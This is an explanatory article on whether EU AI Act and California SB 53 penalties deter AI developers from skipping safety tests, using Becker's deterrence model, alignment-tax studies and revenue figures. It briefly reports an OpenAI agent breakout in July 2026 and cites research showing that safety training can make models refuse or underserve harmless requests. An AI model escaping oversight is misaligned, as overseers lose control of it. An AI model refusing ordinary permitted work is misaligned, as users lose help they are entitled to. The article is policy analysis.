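# Do penalties for breaking AI safety rules exceed the gain from breaking them?

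## When does it pay an AI developer to break a safety rule?

Governments enforce most safety rules for companies by threatening to fine those that break them. A company that expects a violation to cost more than it brings in has a financial reason to obey. Since 2025, governments have applied this approach to developers of the most capable AI systems. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as large language models) since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers large frontier developers, the biggest of the companies that train the most capable models. Both laws rely on financial penalties, and whether these deter a developer depends on what it gains by breaking a rule, how likely a penalty is, and how much the penalty would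 cost.

Suppose a developer has a new model ready to sell, and the AI Act classes it as a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". This category covers the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the whole EU market. Under *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer must evaluate the model, carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and document the results. If the testing would take several weeks, skipping it saves the testers' pay and the computing time, and gets the model to customers ahead of a rival's. But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, may find out. The Commission may then fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (its total sales revenue) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European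 Commission's *Article 101*.

### The alignment tax and the gain from noncompliance

A developer that breaks a safety rule saves something close to what AI researchers call the alignment tax, or safety tax, which is the performance, money or time given up to make an AI system safe. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system works as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making a system safe makes it useless. According to the entry, reality probably falls in between. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of responding, which are to get developers to pay the tax or to do research that lowers it. Penalties are an example of the first because they make it more expensive not to pay.

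In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the researcher Jan Leike divided the cost of aligning a model into three parts. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. Leike suggested measuring it by the extra computing needed to recover that ability. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned version, every query costs twice as much, which is a tax of 100%. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing and paid human feedback that go into alignment. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed that this tax was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The third is delay. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and Leike thought three months would be enough once the tools existed.

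These figures come from old models, and the tax varies a great deal by technique. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for instance, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured an average loss of at most four percentage points across seven benchmarks. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, because a model that tries to help is easier to use.

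Deterrence depends on the gain from noncompliance (G), which is the monetary value to a developer of skipping a legally required measure rather than obeying the law. The alignment tax is a different quantity, and using it to estimate G can give a figure that is too high or too low.

G can be smaller because the law may require much less than full safety. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and keep to it, but largely lets them decide what the framework contains. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, describing the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Some serious events also fall outside the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that a breakout by OpenAI's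 own AI agents in July 2026 triggered neither the disclosure rules nor the enforcement rules of SB 53, though OpenAI made it public anyway. A developer that cuts back on precautions the law doesn't require lowers its alignment tax, but this isn't a gain from noncompliance, because the developer has complied.

Some legal duties, however, cost money without making any model safer. The list in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* starts with technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. A copyright policy takes lawyers' time but does not affect how a model behaves, so skipping it increases G without changing the alignment tax.

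The biggest difference between the alignment tax and G is probably that G includes customers won from or lost to rivals. The alignment tax compares two versions of one company's product, while G compares the company's profits in two situations, and those profits depend on what rivals are doing. Leike argued that in a competitive market, customers who care about some ability will move to whichever developer offers more of it, that they can switch models easily, and that a performance tax of even 10% might therefore be prohibitive. His example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious restrictions and saw less adoption than two competitors with fewer restrictions, though he added that the products also differed in other ways. Skipping a test that costs €5 million could likewise be worth many times that amount if the weeks saved let the developer sign up customers who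 would otherwise have gone to a company that was still testing.

G also depends on what the developer would have done without the law. If it would have run the test anyway, to reassure customers or because its staff insisted, G for that test is zero and the size of the fine doesn't matter. Penalties change what a developer does only when its own reasons for complying are not enough.

### Becker's condition for deterrence

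The standard account of the decision to break a rule comes from the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Expected utility is the average value a person places on the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it readily applies to a company that skips a test.

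Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the function that turns money into utility. With probability p the offender keeps the income minus the punishment; otherwise the offender keeps all of it.

For the developer, let Y₀ be its profit if it obeys. If it breaks the rule it earns Y₀ + G, and loses F if it is sanctioned. Here F, the sanction, is the cost to the violator if penalised, valued at the time of the violation, and p, the sanction probability, is the chance that the violation is detected, proved and penalised. Assume that the company is risk-neutral, which means that it judges a gamble by its average result in money and nothing else. Then U drops out, and the expected profit from breaking the rule is

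p(Y₀ + G − F) + (1 − p)(Y₀ + G) = Y₀ + G − pF.

Obeying yields Y₀. So obeying is the better choice exactly when

pF > G.

The developer obeys when the expected sanction, pF, is greater than the gain, G, or equivalently when p is greater than G/F. This ratio is the break-even probability, the sanction probability at which breaking the rule stops paying. If G/F is above 1, the penalty cannot deter on its own, because no probability is higher than 1.

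A hypothetical developer had turnover of €20 billion last year. The penalty ceiling, the largest fine the law allows, is 3% of that, or €600 million. The developer would gain €300 million by skipping the required test, about five and a half days of sales. The break-even probability is 300/600, or 0.5.

A fine of twice the profit deters this developer only if more than half of such violations end in the full fine. If one in four does, the expected fine is €150 million, and the developer still gains an average of €150 million, net of the fine, by breaking the rule.

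For a risk-neutral offender, only the product pF matters. Becker concluded that because catching people is expensive and fining them costs society almost nothing, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few violators and fine them enormously. In the example, a 5% chance of a €6 billion fine has the same expected value as a 50% chance of a €600 million fine. But €6 billion is 30% of turnover, ten times the legal ceiling. Legal ceilings therefore rule out Becker's policy, and once the fine has reached its maximum, a regulator can increase deterrence only by raising p.

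Becker asked the broader question of what level of enforcement is best for society, counting both the harm from offences and the cost of policing. In some versions of that problem, the right fine depends on the harm instead of the gain. If the legislature wants every developer to run a safety test, the relevant condition is the narrower one for deterrence, pF > G.

### Detection, proof and the decision to penalise

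For a developer to be penalized, somebody has to notice the violation, and the regulator has to prove it and then decide to impose a penalty. The probability of a penalty, p, is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each calculated assuming the previous step succeeded. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, which would be a very good record, p is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, just above the break-even probability of 0.5 in the example.

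A dispute over SB 53 in February 2026 shows how the steps differ in practice. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. Nolan reported that the Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards for such a model, that OpenAI had released it without them, and that this broke the new law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

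Detection was easy in this case because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model, which an outside group could compare. When a company leaves out a test without saying so, outsiders have much less evidence to find.

Proving a violation looked harder. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged that the model lacked this ability, but relied on substitute tests and acknowledged having no definitive way to measure the ability itself. Other safety researchers disagreed with OpenAI's reading and found the text clear. A prosecutor would have to win an argument about what the defendant's own document means, and then perhaps another about whether the model had an ability that nobody can yet measure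 well.

The California Attorney General was responsible for deciding whether to seek a penalty. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If it brought a case and won, the maximum civil penalty would be $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

The AI Act has the same steps. Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, the Commission must find that the provider infringed the rules "intentionally or negligently", so it has to establish fault as well as the missing test. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. It then "may impose" a fine, but the article does not require it to.

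### From the ceiling to the real cost of a fine

Newspaper accounts of AI laws tend to quote the ceiling. The quantity in Becker's condition is F, what the sanction costs the developer as seen from the day it decides whether to run the test, and for a fine this is nearly always less than the ceiling. A simple way to write it is

F = C × s × r ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ

where C is the ceiling, s the share of the ceiling that the regulator imposes, r the share of imposed fines that survives in court on average, t the number of years between violation and payment, and d the company's discount rate, the yearly return it could earn on the money in the meantime.

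The share s is below 1 by design. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account commitments the provider has made, for example under a code of practice. The ceiling leaves room for the worst infringements, and a first offence by a cooperative company is unlikely to be one of them.

Courts can then reduce F further. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act. In 2021 the Luxembourg privacy regulator fined Amazon €746 million over its advertising practices under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A court annulled the fine in March 2026 and told the regulator to reassess the case, according to Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026).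 Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the judges largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Article 101 also makes fines depend on fault and proportionality, so AI developers will be able to appeal on similar grounds.

Days after the Amazon ruling, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that the Italian regulator had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that jurisdiction had moved to Ireland because OpenAI acquired a recognised Irish establishment while the case was under way. The Irish regulator can still take up the case, and neither company is certain to avoid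 a fine. But a developer considering a violation would have to count such a fine at less than its face value.

(One could just as well put the risk of reversal into p. Here p stops at the regulator's decision and everything after that goes into F. It must not be in both.)

The delay before a company pays a fine is easier to overlook. Luxembourg's regulator opened its investigation of Amazon in 2019. Amazon lost its first appeal in March 2025, according to Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine, but won its second a year later, so seven years after the investigation began it had no fine to pay. In Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European base, the regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines since 2018 but collected less than €20 million by early 2026, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).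 Appeals account for most of the gap, because under Irish law the regulator cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it (TheStory.ie, 2026).

A company that pays a penalty late has the use of the money in the meantime. Delay would not change F if the law added interest at the company's own discount rate, but penalty rules do not always add it. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2014) pointed out that the calculation of US cartel fines did not explicitly include interest or inflation, although many years usually pass between the overcharging and the fine.

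In the running example, suppose that the developer pays the full €600 million, but five years after the violation, and that its discount rate is 10%. If it invested €373 million at 10% on the day of the violation, it would have €600 million when the fine was due. So F is €373 million, and the break-even probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.81. For the overall probability to be that high, detection, proof and the decision to penalise would each need a probability of about 93%. If the Commission also imposes only half the ceiling, F falls to €186 million and the break-even probability is about 1.6.

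| Fine in the running example | F | Break-even probability (G = €300m) | Largest gain deterred if p = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ceiling, no delay | €600m | 0.5 | €150m |
| Full ceiling, five years later | €373m | 0.81 | €93m |
| Half the ceiling, five years later | €186m | 1.6 | €47m |

In the last row, the developer would still be €114 million better off for skipping the test even if the AI Office caught every violation and the Commission fined every one. If one in four fines were overturned on appeal (also an invented rate), the break-even probability would rise to about 2.1.

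The result is sensitive to the discount rate, and the 10% used here is an assumption. A company that treated the fine as a near-certain debt might use about 3%, and five years of delay would then raise the break-even probability only from 0.5 to 0.58. A fast-growing company whose investors expect 20% a year would value the same fine at €241 million, and the delay alone would raise the break-even probability to about 1.24. AI developers that are short of capital and racing to grow look more like the second company, so slow enforcement is least effective against the firms with the strongest reasons to hurry.

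The example counts only the fine, but F should include everything the developer loses because of the sanction, including legal fees, managers' time, customers, and the effects of any order to change or withdraw the product. These other losses can matter more than the fine. After losing the Amazon fine in court, the Luxembourg regulator, CNPD (2026), said it had still secured Amazon's compliance on data processing. If the AI Office could make the developer stop selling the model until it had run the test, the developer might lose its head start and, with it, much of the €300 million.

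### What the model assumes

Risk neutrality is a fair approximation for a company with €20 billion in sales, which a €600 million fine would hurt but not ruin. It fits a small company less well. In Becker's model, a risk-averse offender responds more to a larger punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its probability, and the reverse holds for an offender who likes risk. Judges have long said that certainty of punishment deters better than severity, which in this model implies that the offenders they see like taking risks. The early statistics Becker cites in support concern felonies such as robbery and car theft, so they are weak evidence about corporate boards. For a risk-averse developer, the break-even probability is lower than G/F, and the figures in the table overstate how much enforcement is needed to deter it.

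The calculation also treats p as a known number. Becker explicitly denied assuming perfect knowledge, and a developer acts on its own estimate of p. A company that thinks it has a 10% chance of being fined will act on 10%, even if the true chance is 50%. SB 53 and the AI Act are so new that there is very little enforcement history to estimate from, and two competent legal departments could arrive at quite different numbers. Early cases will affect companies that weren't involved in them, because other developers will use them to estimate p.

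The values of p and F may also depend on each other. Parkinson argues in *Endogenous Deterrence Costs* that the probability of detection, the rate of prosecution and the size of the punishment affect one another, so a legislature cannot change one and expect the others to stay the same. For example, inspectors may respond to the size of the penalty.

*Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) points out that regulation binds only firms that take part in the regulated activity, so a firm can stay out instead of obeying or breaking the rule. An AI developer could keep a model off the European market. If compliance cost more than European sales were worth, a fine large enough to make violation unprofitable would lead the developer to withhold the model from Europe rather than test it. The article also notes that regulators reward firms with a good compliance record, so a developer that values such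 treatment risks losing it as well as being fined if it breaks a rule.

Finally, managers decide whether to break a rule and shareholders pay the fine, but the model treats the company as a single person. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch, and who expects to leave before the appeals are over, might treat F as close to zero, however large it is for the company. Conversely, an executive who would lose their job in a public scandal may refuse a violation that would be very profitable for shareholders. The condition pF > G describes the company's interest, so it predicts the company's conduct only as far as the people in charge share that interest.

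## How much does a developer gain by skipping safety measures?

The gain from noncompliance, G, has three main parts: the performance a model loses when its developer makes it safer, the money spent on tests, staff and documents, and the sales lost while customers wait. Researchers have measured the performance loss many times, though mostly on small open models. Estimates of the spending come largely from organisations with a stake in the debate over regulation. The lost sales depend on how much the developer sells, and for the largest developers they are probably bigger than the other two parts combined.

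The calculations below use a hypothetical developer with sales of €40 billion a year, twice those of the developer in the earlier example. OpenAI's sales were running at roughly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

### Lost performance

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as a difference between two test scores:

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

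Here Φ is the model's score on a set of tests of general ability, measured before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference but counts any improvement as a tax of zero. The first version, which allows a negative tax, is better for estimating G because some safety training raises scores, and a developer that skipped it would lose that improvement.

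Early results showed that alignment training substantially weakened a model's other abilities. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) had OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, write several answers to each prompt. They then trained it on the answer rated highest by a scoring model built to imitate human preferences. As these ratings rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Its scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The team tried several remedies, all of which reduced these losses but gave up some of the improvement in alignment. Averaging the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from before and after the alignment stage was one of the simplest remedies and almost the best.

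The losses looked worse in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. The model then gave harmful answers to 0.8% of harmful questions, down from 60.4%. But its average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on a second dataset instead, with long and varied reasoning, lowered the score by only about seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

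A commercial developer would be unlikely to release a model that had lost half its score, so these experiments are better evidence about crude safety training than about how much performance a developer must give up for safety. The crude training took about ten minutes on eight chips. In work published in 2026, researchers looked for the cause of the damage and removed much of it.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose ability because they imitate another model's text. They asked the model to rephrase the safety examples in its own words, removed rephrasings that were rambling or included comments on the task, and trained it on the rest. When the safety examples were short refusals, this cut the loss of ability from 39 points to 9. Average safety fell slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%.

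OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, changes the training step, not the data. It uses a small sample of general tasks to work out which changes to the weights would affect the model's other abilities, and removes those changes from each safety update. With OGPSA, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, kept nearly all of its score on a test of following instructions. Meta's Llama3.1-8B benefited less. Its score on the same test fell from 67.3 to 57.7 with OGPSA, compared with 43.3 after ordinary safety training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Qwen model did slightly worse with OGPSA than without it.

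SAVeR², published in November 2026, uses a similar correction and mixes mathematics and coding problems into the safety training. This training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 65.8 to 94.3 and its general ability score by half a point. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points of general ability. The team also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is much closer in size to a commercial model. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

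| Experiment | Model and measure | Before | Simpler safety training | Improved method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, average of three tests | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 (less safe) |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, average of four tests | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues (OGPSA) | Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Sun and colleagues (SAVeR²) | 14B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average of five tests | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

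Developers can also begin safety training earlier. Tice and colleagues, whose models lost at most four points on average, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the text from which the model first learns language. When the model had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, this cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only in the last tenth of that training, so a developer could apply the method to a model it had already built.

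The tax that matters for G is the lowest one among the methods that would satisfy the law. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks but largely lets them choose the technique, so a provider that can use SAVeR² need not count the losses from 1,000 canned refusals. In the 2026 results, the lowest tax is between zero and a few points.

Differences as small as a gain of half a point or a loss of 0.7 points are also hard to interpret and may be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had trouble separating the best models. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

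A bigger reason for caution about "near zero" is that tests of mathematics and coding rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. They therefore reveal little about how often the model refuses harmless requests, which customers do notice. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model refused under 5% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious. After training it refused 48%, or 22% when the team added a correction for this problem. The uncorrected version also appears to be the one whose general ability barely changed, since the safety scores match.

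Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested whether safety behaviour makes a model's answers less helpful even when it doesn't refuse. They took four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters, made a copy of each with its tendency to refuse removed, and had another AI model judge which version answered harmless but sensitive-sounding questions more helpfully. On two of the three question sets, the originals and the copies refused at nearly the same rate, but the originals still lost comparisons, mostly because their answers were less practical and less complete. The loss in helpfulness was generally greater for users writing in languages other than English. The researchers picked questions likely to trigger safety behaviour, so the results overstate the loss across ordinary use. A developer that sells to hospitals or security companies, whose everyday questions sound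 alarming, might see losses closer to those in the study.

Converting lost points into lost money requires a guess about how customers will react. If the tax is too small for them to notice, it adds nothing to G. If over-caution reduces sales by 1%, the developer in the example loses €400 million a year.

### Tests, staff and documents

The European Commission published the best-known cost estimates for the AI Act when it proposed the law in 2021. It estimated that for an average "high-risk" system worth €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000–7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000–7,500, for a total of 5–9% of the system's value. The Commission wanted the law passed, so it had a reason to keep the estimate low.

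The Center for Data Innovation, in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a small company deploying one high-risk system up to €400,000. The Center is a think tank that argues for light regulation, and its parent organisation takes money from technology companies. CEPS, a Brussels research institute, defended its own work on the Commission's cost study. It replied that the €31 billion rested on a misreading of the study, because the highest rate applied only to companies that had none of the required practices in place.

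Neither side was estimating the cost to a company like OpenAI. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and 5–9% of a product's value would be far too high a cost for documenting and testing a model that brings in billions. Most of these costs depend on the staff and computing needed, and neither grows in proportion to sales.

Suppose that complying with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models takes 50 people at €500,000 each a year, including overheads, and another €25 million a year for computing and outside testers. These assumptions are deliberately high. The total is €50 million a year, equal to about eleven hours of AI sales for the developer in the example.

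California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer has to follow its own safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Assuming again, this time that the work takes ten people at the same cost per person, compliance would come to €5 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar, so a company that complies with one law has already done much of the work for the other. The cost would be much higher if a developer's framework committed it to expensive safeguards, but that would be the developer's own choice.

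Research on safety training gives a partial check on the computing costs. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time to train each of their models, which would cost €60,000 at an assumed €3 an hour. Safety documents made up about 1% of the training text, so safety accounted for only a small part of that sum, though generating the documents cost extra. Even if a commercial developer's bill were a thousand times the whole €60,000, it would be €60 million. Techniques that protect performance can also lengthen training. OGPSA increased the length of one training run by about 60%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, but this increase applies only to the safety stage, which is a small fraction of the work of building a model.

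The direct costs of safety measures could plausibly reach €200 million for a developer that tests every release heavily and pays several outside groups to repeat the work, but they are unlikely to reach billions.

### What a month is worth

Anthropic had the higher sales of the two large independent developers in late 2026. In a filing with the US securities regulator, it reported run-rate revenue, the latest pace of sales projected over twelve months, of about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). That was $10 billion more than a month earlier (钛媒体, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026) and more than twelve times the figure a year earlier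 (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company also warned in the filing that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026).

OpenAI's growth has been less even. Its third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months before, and the quarter was running almost 20% below the company's projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported a figure close to $70 billion, citing people familiar with the finances. The two accounts of September differ by about $20 billion, which shows that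 annualised revenue is an imprecise figure. A comparable figure for Google is harder to isolate because it sells its Gemini models inside a much larger business.

The sales lost to a delay are then

lost sales = R × (t ÷ 365) × λ

where R is annual sales, t the length of the delay in days, and λ the share of sales during that time that the delay costs. A delay does not stop a developer from selling the models it already has, so λ is well below 1. At €40 billion a year, 30 days of sales are worth about €3.3 billion, and losing a tenth of them costs about €330 million.

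A λ of a tenth is a fair guess for a developer in a period of rapid growth but too high for one whose sales are flat. Anthropic's growth in October gives a rough check. If its run rate had stayed at September's $71 billion, its monthly sales at the end of October would have been about $830 million, or 12%, lower. A delay that deprived Anthropic of a whole month of growth would therefore have a λ of about 0.12. This estimate is high, because some of the growth surely came from customers making more use of models already on sale. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not change in October or November, so the same calculation gives zero.

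G is measured in profit, and a developer that loses sales doesn't necessarily lose the same amount of profit. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in one quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026), though 24/7 Wall St. put its operating loss at $567 million.

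Even an unprofitable company can be worse off when it loses a sale. The loss depends on which costs disappear along with the customer, and many of the developers' costs would remain. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. If a launch slips by a month, it still owes the money for the chips. But a developer that is short of computing power could use the idle chips to serve other customers or do research, which would reduce the loss. Counting lost sales at full value therefore gives an upper estimate of lost profit, and half that value might be more accurate.

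### Amodei's proposed wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal is not yet binding, but it makes a useful test because it specifies how long developers would wait.

| Sales lost if λ is a tenth | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
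| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer in the example (€40bn a year) | €0.33bn | €0.66bn | €0.99bn |
| OpenAI ($50bn) | $0.41bn | $0.82bn | $1.23bn |
| Anthropic ($81bn) | $0.67bn | $1.33bn | $2.00bn |

These figures assume that the next model reaches customers a full 60 or 90 days later, and Amodei's wait would probably delay it by less. The developer could carry on with its research during the wait, using its older models. Suppose that the stronger model would make research s times as fast. After a wait of w days, the developer finishes the next model later by

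w × (1 − 1/s)

days, provided that the project takes longer than the wait. If the stronger model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the next release by 20 to 30 days, which would cost Anthropic about $440–670 million in sales. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 30 to 45 days. Only a model that made research enormously faster would turn a 90-day wait into a delay of nearly 90 days.

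The more a model can speed up AI research, the more a developer gains by ignoring the wait, so the gain is largest for the models the rule is meant to slow down. The developer also knows the value of s far better than any regulator does.

Unlike a testing rule, a waiting rule costs each developer much less than the table suggests if all of them obey it, because none falls behind the others. But G is the gain from breaking the rule while rivals obey, and a developer that did so would be the only one to get the extra weeks.

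### Leads that last, and customers who want safety

The calculation so far assumes that a developer loses sales only during the delay. If a rival's head start lasted beyond the delay, G would be far larger. If one missed month had kept Anthropic's sales $10 billion a year below their actual path for the following year, the company would have lost $10 billion in sales, twelve times the monthly figure.

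A lead may last because businesses build software around a particular model, train their staff to use it and sign contracts for a year or more. Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying over $100,000 a year, according to 钛媒体, and a customer spending that much probably switches suppliers less readily than a person with a monthly subscription. A developer could also use its better model to improve the next one, so that a short lead grows. Some theorists treat AI development as a race for one large prize, in which a few weeks might decide the winner.

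The recent record gives only mixed support to this. OpenAI's sales jumped 50% in the third quarter after a period of slower growth, and The Information attributed the recovery to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. So new releases do bring in revenue quickly, which supports a large λ. But if a company can recover within a quarter of falling behind, its rivals' lead did not last long. OpenAI's sales then went flat again. These swings may mean that customers switch easily, in which case most of the gain from a rushed launch would disappear when the next competitor released something better.

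A developer that skips safety measures can also lose customers, and that loss has to be subtracted from G. A bank or a hospital may refuse to buy a model without seeing test results. A model that leaks data or deletes files loses sales even if no regulator finds out. Alignment can also make a product more attractive in itself, as it did with InstructGPT. If a missing test report put off buyers who account for 1% of the example developer's sales, the loss would be €400 million a year. That is more than the €380 million the developer would save by skipping both €50 million of work and a 30-day delay, so G would be negative and the developer would run the test even if no law required it.

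Anthropic makes safety a large part of its public image, but its growth is only weak evidence that safety attracts customers. They may be buying Claude because it writes good code, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned with fewer precautions. The growth does count against the view that a developer known for caution must lose its customers.

When a regulator publicly finds a developer in breach, the sales the developer loses as a result already count towards the sanction, F. Subtracting them from G as well would count them twice.

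### A low, middle and high estimate

The three estimates below are for one violation by the developer selling €40 billion a year. In the low case, it skips paperwork that would not have delayed a launch. In the middle case, it skips a test that would have delayed a launch by 30 days. In the high case, complying would have delayed the launch by 90 days, let a rival keep its lead for another year, and driven away some customers through over-cautious behaviour.

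| Part of G | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost performance | 0 | 0 | €400m |
| Tests, staff and documents | €5m | €50m | €200m |
| Sales lost during the delay | 0 | €330m | €990m |
| Sales lost in the following year | 0 | 0 | €4,000m |
| **Total** | **€5m** | **€380m** | **€5,590m** |
| Share of annual sales | 0.01% | 1% | 14% |

The zero for lost performance in the middle column is based on the 2026 experiments, which measured hardly any change in general ability, although none of them used a leading commercial model. The €40 billion in sales is invented but close to what a real developer has reported. Everything else is an assumption: the staff numbers, the lengths of the delays, the 1% of customers lost to over-caution, and a lead that costs a tenth of sales for a year. The low case would turn negative if even a few customers wanted to see the paperwork. All three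 columns count lost sales at full value. If half of each lost sale were profit, the middle figure would fall to about €215 million.

The share of sales lost during the delay is arguably the input best grounded in market data. Anthropic's October growth implies a share of about 12%, while OpenAI's flat autumn implies none. The result also depends heavily on this share. The middle estimate is again about €215 million if the share is 5%, and about €710 million if it is 20%.

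## What penalties do AI developers face, and how would a violation be found?

The maximum penalties for breaking AI safety rules vary about as widely as the gains from doing so. If a developer with annual sales of €40 billion left out a required safety test, the European Commission could fine it up to €1.2 billion, while California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. The chance that anyone would discover the missing test is harder to establish than either maximum.

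### The EU ceilings

Two articles of the AI Act set the fines that developers face. Article 99 covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. Article 101 covers the general-purpose models that many of those products run on. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives both articles as amended in July 2026.

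| Violation | Ceiling, whichever is higher | Developer with €40bn turnover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices (Article 99) | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35m | €2.8bn |
| Most other duties for AI systems (Article 99) | 3% or €15m | €1.2bn |
| False or incomplete information to authorities (Article 99) | 1% or €7.5m | €400m |
| Any breach by a provider of a general-purpose model (Article 101) | 3% or €15m | €1.2bn |

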